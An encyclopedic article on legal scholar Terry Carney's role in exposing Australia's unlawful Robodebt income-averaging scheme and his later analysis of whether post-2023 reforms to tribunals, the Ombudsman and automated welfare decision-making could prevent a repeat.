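On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court made orders in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a debt calculated by averaging her income. Victoria Legal Aid, one of the bodies Carney had criticised for inactivity, acted for her. The government consented to a declaration that its demand was invalid. The information before the decision-maker could not have established that she owed a debt under sections 1222A and 1223 of the Social Security Act, and there was no basis for the 10 per cent penalty.

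Carney had built his argument on these sections, and the central point is the same as his, that an average alone cannot establish a debt. But the parties had agreed on the orders, so the court did not have to decide between competing arguments and did not rule on the practical onus or the Briginshaw principle. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes the court as having found the scheme unlawful. Strictly, the court declared one woman's debt invalid on terms that the government accepted, although the same reasoning applied to every other debt based on averaging alone.

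### Evidence to the royal commission

Carney gave evidence in Brisbane on 24 January 2023. He said he had doubted the scheme "from the get-go", when he first saw it in the budget papers. He could find no legal foundation for it and thought he must be missing something. He agreed with counsel that the department's failure to argue the legal question had no precedent. When a major policy was at stake, the department usually appealed quickly or went to the Federal Court.

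In his written statement he called the lack of appeals "the main reason" the scheme had lasted so long, whereas he had not ranked the seven safeguards in his list. He claimed only that publicity would have ended the scheme much sooner, which is more cautious than his later remark to the ABC that the harm might have stopped at a few hundred people. When the ABC asked whether the department had known it would lose an appeal, he said this was speculation on his part.

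The royal commission's report, published in July 2023, has subheadings on Carney's decision and on "the Carney article". He compared reading the report to reading his own obituary. Holmes accepted his central legal point and found that the Department of Human Services had "felt free to reject the reasoning" of his rulings and others like them. She agreed with him that the safeguards had failed. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), she found it disheartening that the Ombudsman and the tribunal had not hindered the scheme. She also criticised two bodies that are not on Carney's list, the Office of Legal Services Coordination, which oversees government legal work, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner.

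Nickels, writing about Carney's 2026 award, says the commission's report cites his work 118 times, but The Canberra Times reported in 2023 that his name appears 118 times. The newspaper is almost certainly right. Much of the report's discussion of Carney concerns his tribunal decisions and his treatment by the government, and a count of his name would include those passages and the headings. Nickels's figure probably came from the same count.

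### The anti-corruption report

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings on 11 March 2026 (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, of the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, of the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former minister Scott Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence.

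The investigators also traced how officials handled Carney's March 2017 ruling. Nearly three weeks later, the national manager of appeals, Elizabeth Bundy, had not heard of it. Her team was tracking only cases from the new online system, and she assumed that this debt, of $7,452, had come from the older manual process. She wrote, "We need to escalate this ASAP". In April she told the department's lawyers that if they weren't appealing against such decisions, they were accepting them as correct. A summary sent to Musolino in May predicted that the tribunal's second tier "would not decide differently".

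Musolino was one of the four people the anti-corruption commission cleared. The royal commission had inferred that she lied to Leon about the law, since an experienced lawyer should have known that no general principle allows a decision-maker to rely on the best available evidence. The anti-corruption commission disagreed, concluding that she had garbled a real principle. Under that principle, an official usually has no duty to look for more evidence, and so may refuse an application the applicant has failed to support. It does not extend to reducing a benefit, which is much the same distinction that Justice Woodward drew in *McDonald*.

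The commission therefore agreed with Carney about the law but excused Musolino, the department's chief lawyer, who had rejected his view. It was deciding only whether she had been dishonest, and it declined to judge whether she had shown enough skill and care. It also cautioned that the weakness of the department's case was less obvious in January 2017 than it seems now, though Carney has always called the issue simple. That caution carries less weight for the period after March, when the department had his reasons in writing. The commission inferred that Musolino had read and understood his ruling. If so, she had the correct argument in 2017 but honestly preferred the wrong one because her own specialists had given it to her.

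## Later work on automated decisions in welfare

Since the royal commission reported, Carney has examined whether Australia could now stop another Robodebt. He addressed the question in a public lecture in December 2025, which the *Sydney Law Review* published the next year, and at greater length in a 2026 article in the *Melbourne University Law Review*. In both, he credits the government with repairing the ways people can challenge individual decisions, but thinks it has done far less about errors that affect thousands of people at once. In the lecture, he compared relying on individual appeals to deal with such errors to fighting a plague of grasshoppers with "a child's pop gun".

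### What he means by automation

In the Melbourne article, Carney defines automated decision-making (ADM) as the use of computation to replace a government decision or judgment. Software that only helps an official to decide does not count. He reserves the term artificial intelligence for systems that produce predictions, recommendations or similar outputs without explicit programming. ADM can therefore be quite crude, but he thinks it is a stretch to call Robodebt even ADM, because the department had mostly just removed the staff who checked the results of an existing data-matching process. His earlier usage was less clear. In 2018 he called Robodebt machine learning, and in a book chapter, *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), he treated ADM as a subset of AI.

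He wrote in the same chapter that "automation as such has not been the issue". Centrelink's early computer systems saved a great deal of work and prevented some bad errors while the agency was losing experienced staff. He blamed the later rush into digital services, along with failures of governance, design, ethics and law.

But *The Automated Welfare State* also contains an objection that would apply even to some lawful and competently run automation. Software handles large numbers of cases by standardising them, and Carney wanted the government to reject any automation that removes the discretion or personal judgment a program needs. One of his examples is Nadia, a chatbot for disability services that was supposed to read users' emotions. The agency abandoned it after a pilot because a single wrong decision might disrupt someone's life.

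### Testing the reforms

Robodebt ended because it was illegal and a court case finally forced the government to act. Carney therefore imagines a new welfare scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except the illegality, such as one built on a mathematical mistake. He also imagines one that uses machine learning or a large language model. He doubts that either scheme, had it existed before the recent reforms, would have ended without a change of government.

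People can challenge automation only if they know about it. Carney expects they might find out that the new scheme used automated decision-making, but not how it worked. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that significantly affect people, but not to explain how the program works. Federal agencies must also publish statements about their use of AI, but researchers found in February 2026 that compliance was patchy. Someone who already suspects automation can make a freedom of information request, but cabinet documents are exempt, and savings measures like Robodebt begin in cabinet.

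The royal commission wanted to end that automatic cabinet exemption, and Carney reports that the government refused. The Australian Government says it accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. The commission lists 57, and the missing one is probably the recommendation to end the exemption.

The Administrative Review Tribunal (ART), which replaced the AAT on 14 October 2024, is free and informal in welfare cases, but getting a case there can be difficult. People must first complete an internal review, for which the department allows itself 49 days and sometimes takes much longer. They also need a "decision" to challenge. Under a 1990 High Court ruling, this generally means the final result of a process, so an earlier step may not be reviewable even if it determines the outcome. During Robodebt the department exploited this rule by delaying or refusing to make the formal decision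 that would have let people go to the tribunal.

Carney would widen the definition for social security, but not to cover every automated step. People could challenge an algorithm that assigns them to a type of employment service, but not one that picks files for a fraud investigator, because a human investigator makes the same choice and using an algorithm does no additional harm.

His main evidence that review reaches too few people is his estimate that only one Robodebt in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent, reached the AAT. He divided the number of cases that royal commission staff had identified by the 794,000 debts. The commission counted 431 decisions against the department, or one debt in about 1,840, which rounds to Carney's percentage. But that count leaves out the 114 cases in which tribunal members accepted averaging, and including them gives one in about 1,460.

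Counting people instead of debts raises the rate again. If each of those 545 cases involved a different person, about one in 965 of the 526,000 people affected reached the tribunal. All of these figures are approximate because nobody had labelled the cases as Robodebts, so staff had to search the files for suspiciously steady earnings. Carney's figure is a little too low for the point he uses it to make, but any of these figures would support his conclusion.

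Much of the new law is meant to give individual rulings wider effect. The ART must publish all decisions, including those at the first tier, that its president considers legally significant or important for government policy. The president can send an important case to a Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three members, which must include the president or a deputy. Other members don't have to follow the panel's decisions, but those who aren't judges must take them into account in similar cases. The tribunal can also compel a department to attend a hearing, whereas in 2017 Carney could only demand written submissions.

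The president must also tell ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council about systemic issues, meaning faults that affect many decisions. The council is an advisory body that the government defunded in 2015 and has since revived. An agency has three months to tell the council what it has done about a referral.

Kyrou described these powers in March 2024, while they were still in a bill, and was confident that together they would prevent another Robodebt. He thought they would have brought the scheme's illegality to the president's attention by March 2017, when Carney made his first ruling. The president could have sent the next similar case to the panel and published the result. The department might have settled that case to avoid a ruling, but the president could still have alerted ministers and the council.

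Carney calls the powers a considerable advance but is less confident about their effect, and the early record supports his caution. The ART made its first referral in December 2024, over what he calls the apportionment scandal. When someone's pay covered work in two benefit fortnights, Centrelink had to decide how much was earned in each. Payslips seldom showed the days worked, so for years Centrelink guessed, in a way the law did not allow. The tribunal spotted the problem quickly, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. The tribunal made no referral about the unlawful penalties for unemployed people discussed below.

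The ART had also published only 104 social security decisions by the end of July 2025, a little over 2 per cent of the 4,358 social security cases it had finalised by the end of June. Most cases raise no new point of law, and this is still an improvement on the AAT's first tier, which published nothing. But second-tier welfare hearings are no longer public, so outsiders depend more on the tribunal to recognise which rulings matter.

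Speed is a more serious difficulty. At its peak Robodebt produced 20,000 debts a week, so a department that took its full three months to answer a referral would issue another 260,000 before it replied. Kyrou makes a good case that the reforms would have exposed the scheme, but not that they would have done so before it harmed a very large number of people.

Other reforms strengthen the Ombudsman. Since 2025, agency heads and their staff have had a legal duty to assist the office, which also has wider access to records. Carney welcomes this but notes that the Ombudsman already had strong powers during Robodebt and did not use them.

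A faulty scheme may continue even after it is exposed if the government wants the savings. The law obliges an agency to report what it has done about a referral, but not to fix the problem. In the apportionment case, the department did suspend debt recovery fairly promptly after the AAT ruled against it in 2024. Parliament then retrospectively validated the old method, and the government offered those affected up to $600 each, at a total cost of $286 million. Carney accepts that nobody could have worked out the exact amounts without daily pay records. He contrasts this with Britain, where the government decided it would cost too much to rebuild Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, to fix a similar problem.

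### Penalties for unemployed people

The Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) is a partly automated system that penalises people who miss job-search requirements. If someone misses an appointment, the system suspends their payment and restores it, with back pay, when they comply. Repeated failures add demerit points, which a phone app displays as movement from a green zone towards a red one. Someone who continues to fail can lose half of a payment, then all of it. Private employment companies make many of the decisions in this process.

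In April 2022 a change in the law made cancelling payments a discretionary penalty rather than a mandatory one, so someone had to consider the person's circumstances first, but nobody changed the computer system to match. According to Carney, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in August 2025 that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had waited ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem. It had also gone more than three years without introducing the digital safeguards the same reforms required.

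The department had commissioned a separate review from the consulting firm Deloitte, which could not assure it that any part of the system complied with the law. Carney takes his figures on the system's scale from that review. Only about 50 decisions a quarter end in a permanent loss of payment, but in one quarter 194,670 of the 641,135 people with requirements to meet (about 30 per cent) had a payment suspended. The Ombudsman warned that even a short suspension can be "catastrophic" for someone who needs the money for food or rent. The tribunal cannot review suspensions or demerit points, because they are not final decisions.

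Economic Justice Australia, a welfare rights body, identified a further error. People had 28 days to get back in touch with their employment provider, but the system counted from the missed contact instead of from the day it first notified them. This put about 310,000 people at risk of having their payments cancelled.

Carney argues that the government cannot simply switch the TCF off, because it has long contracts with the employment companies and both major parties support conditions on welfare. He expects repairs to take two years or more, and compares them to renovating a decrepit house while living in it. He also considers contracting-out on this scale fundamentally incompatible with proper accountability. The Ombudsman's second report, in December 2025, gives this view some support. The companies kept minimal records, and 61 per cent of the overturned decisions changed because of newly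 disclosed information. However, the department itself failed to reprogram the system in 2022, and bringing the companies' work back into government would not have prevented that.

In December 2025 the department promised that public servants would again be involved in decisions on penalties. Carney notes that by August 2026 the department planned to restart some of the paused parts from 26 October.

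### Disability budgets

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) gives people with disability individual budgets for their support. The agency that runs it has been looking for a more standardised way to set these budgets, partly to control costs and partly because the existing process favours people who can pay for specialist reports. An earlier plan would have used assessment scores to assign each person one of 400 template budgets. The government dropped the plan in July 2021 after critics called it "robo-planning".

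In September 2025 the agency chose a new assessment tool, version 6 of the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN). Accredited assessors will use it in interviews, and the agency will set each person's budget without relying on reports from that person's own specialists. Carney expected trials to begin in mid-2026. The agency has also tested using Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to draft budgets for human planners to consider.

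Carney and Georgia van Toorn have used the term "grey holes" for decisions that are effectively beyond outside review, even if a formal right of appeal exists. Under I-CAN, a person will still be able to go to the tribunal, but Carney expects it to do little more than repeat the scoring. If the tool gives too little weight to a need that varies from week to week, repeating the scoring accurately will reproduce the mistake. Carney had seen this happen in the 1990s, when the government replaced an inquiry into whether a disability pension applicant could actually work with a minimum score on a set of impairment tables.

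His case here is weaker than his case against the TCF, as he partly concedes. No court or Ombudsman has found the new tool unlawful, and consistent scoring may treat people more equally than a process that rewards those with money and contacts. He also thinks even this limited review can do some good.

Provisions added to the NDIS legislation in 2026 allow a computer to carry out specific administrative actions. The government's stated aim was to keep a role for human officials and preserve rights of review. Notices must tell people when a computer program made the decision. Carney finds this promising, as long as people with very different levels of literacy and English can understand the notice and act on it. But the notice will not remove a grey hole, because someone who learns that a computer set part of their budget may still get only a repeat of the same calculation.

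### What he would change

The royal commission recommended a legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, and access for independent experts to the algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated systems. The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper on the subject in November 2024, and Carney and six colleagues made a submission in reply in January 2025. Carney draws on that submission to argue that the consultation paper neglected monitoring and enforcement. He thinks the other protections would be weak without them.

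Carney wants complete transparency about automated decision-making in welfare, including a right to see the code on request. His main example is the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, a decades-old statistical formula that decides how much help an unemployed person receives. The government has kept the formula secret and publishes no data on how often it is wrong. Staff do not routinely check its results, and nobody can appeal against them. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the instrument. If a software company refuses to disclose how its product works, Carney thinks the government should build its own, even if that costs more.

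He presents this as what the royal commission intended, but it goes further than the commission's wording. The commission wanted algorithms made available "to enable independent expert scrutiny", and the government could perhaps do that by giving experts confidential access. His rule would also be hard to apply to fraud detection, where publishing the code might show people how to avoid being flagged.

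Carney wants the government to tell people about automation as soon as the information is useful to them, and again when it tells them about their right to appeal. He also favours a proposal by two legal scholars, Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng, for an audit body that would review individual cases and continually check that systems were working properly. This is the most important of his proposals, because a regulator that looks for errors itself does not depend on the tiny fraction of people who appeal.

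Carney wants that regulator to focus on harm. Many proposals for AI regulation would sort systems by risk and apply the strictest rules to the riskiest. He argues that apportionment would have seemed low-risk because each fortnight's error was usually small, yet it produced at least 100,000 wrong payments. Officials deciding which losses matter may also misjudge how a small debt or an accusation of cheating affects someone with very little money.

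The argument works well against a scheme that rates each decision separately, but less well against one that multiplies the likely error by the number of people exposed. The second kind of scheme would have ranked apportionment much higher. A regulator concerned with harm would also have to estimate risk to decide which systems to examine first. Carney's preferred list of harms, by Colin Watson and colleagues in Britain, includes wasted time and money and loss of control. He admits that it omits the speed and scale of automated welfare decisions, which are central to his own argument.

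Carney has become more sceptical of co-design, in which systems are designed with the people who use them. In *The Automated Welfare State* he called a commitment to genuine co-design "a non-negotiable first step". By 2026 he thought it offered little, because governments tend to consult people after they have already chosen a system, and no government will publicise a large savings measure before the budget. He wanted such measures to at least start as trials that the government could still change, and the finance department to accept that the savings might shrink.

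### Whether regulating technology is enough

Paul Henman, who signed the January 2025 submission with Carney, has argued that the cause of Robodebt was a public service culture too eager to please ministers, not a failure of technology. If he is right, rules about algorithms may miss the cause, since officials who ignored legal advice and tribunal rulings could ignore an audit too. Carney accepts much of this and notes that, in a separate case that came to light in October 2025, human or process failures alone led Centrelink to recover too much from some debtors. The two views are compatible if culture explains why officials started Robodebt and would not stop it, and automation explains how it reached so many people so quickly.

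Carney also relies on Jacob Priergaard's account of the budget process. Another department set welfare policy, so when the department that delivered welfare had to find savings, it could only cut the cost of its services or pursue more debts. The reforms since Robodebt have not removed that pressure.

The government has so far preferred lighter rules. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped earlier proposals for a separate AI law with mandatory guardrails, after the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, recommended pausing them. It relies on existing law and on a policy that requires agencies to assess risks and make someone accountable for each use of AI. Such a policy is quicker to update than legislation and less likely to discourage useful systems. But the duty to act as a model litigant was also government policy, and it did not stop the department from withholding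 adverse rulings during Robodebt. In July 2026 the government promised a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies, led by the Attorney-General. Carney thought it had too little detail to justify much optimism.

In the lecture, Carney concludes that neither law nor regulators alone can prevent such failures or correct them quickly, and that public attitudes also matter. He cites Priergaard's comparison with the Netherlands, where a scandal over child benefits affected families of every kind and produced a strong demand for reform. Robodebt's victims were mainly unemployed, and Carney sees little sign that the Australian media have since become less hostile to unemployed people. Even a regulator with all the powers he wants would need ministers willing to fund it and act on its findings, and the people it would protect have little political support.
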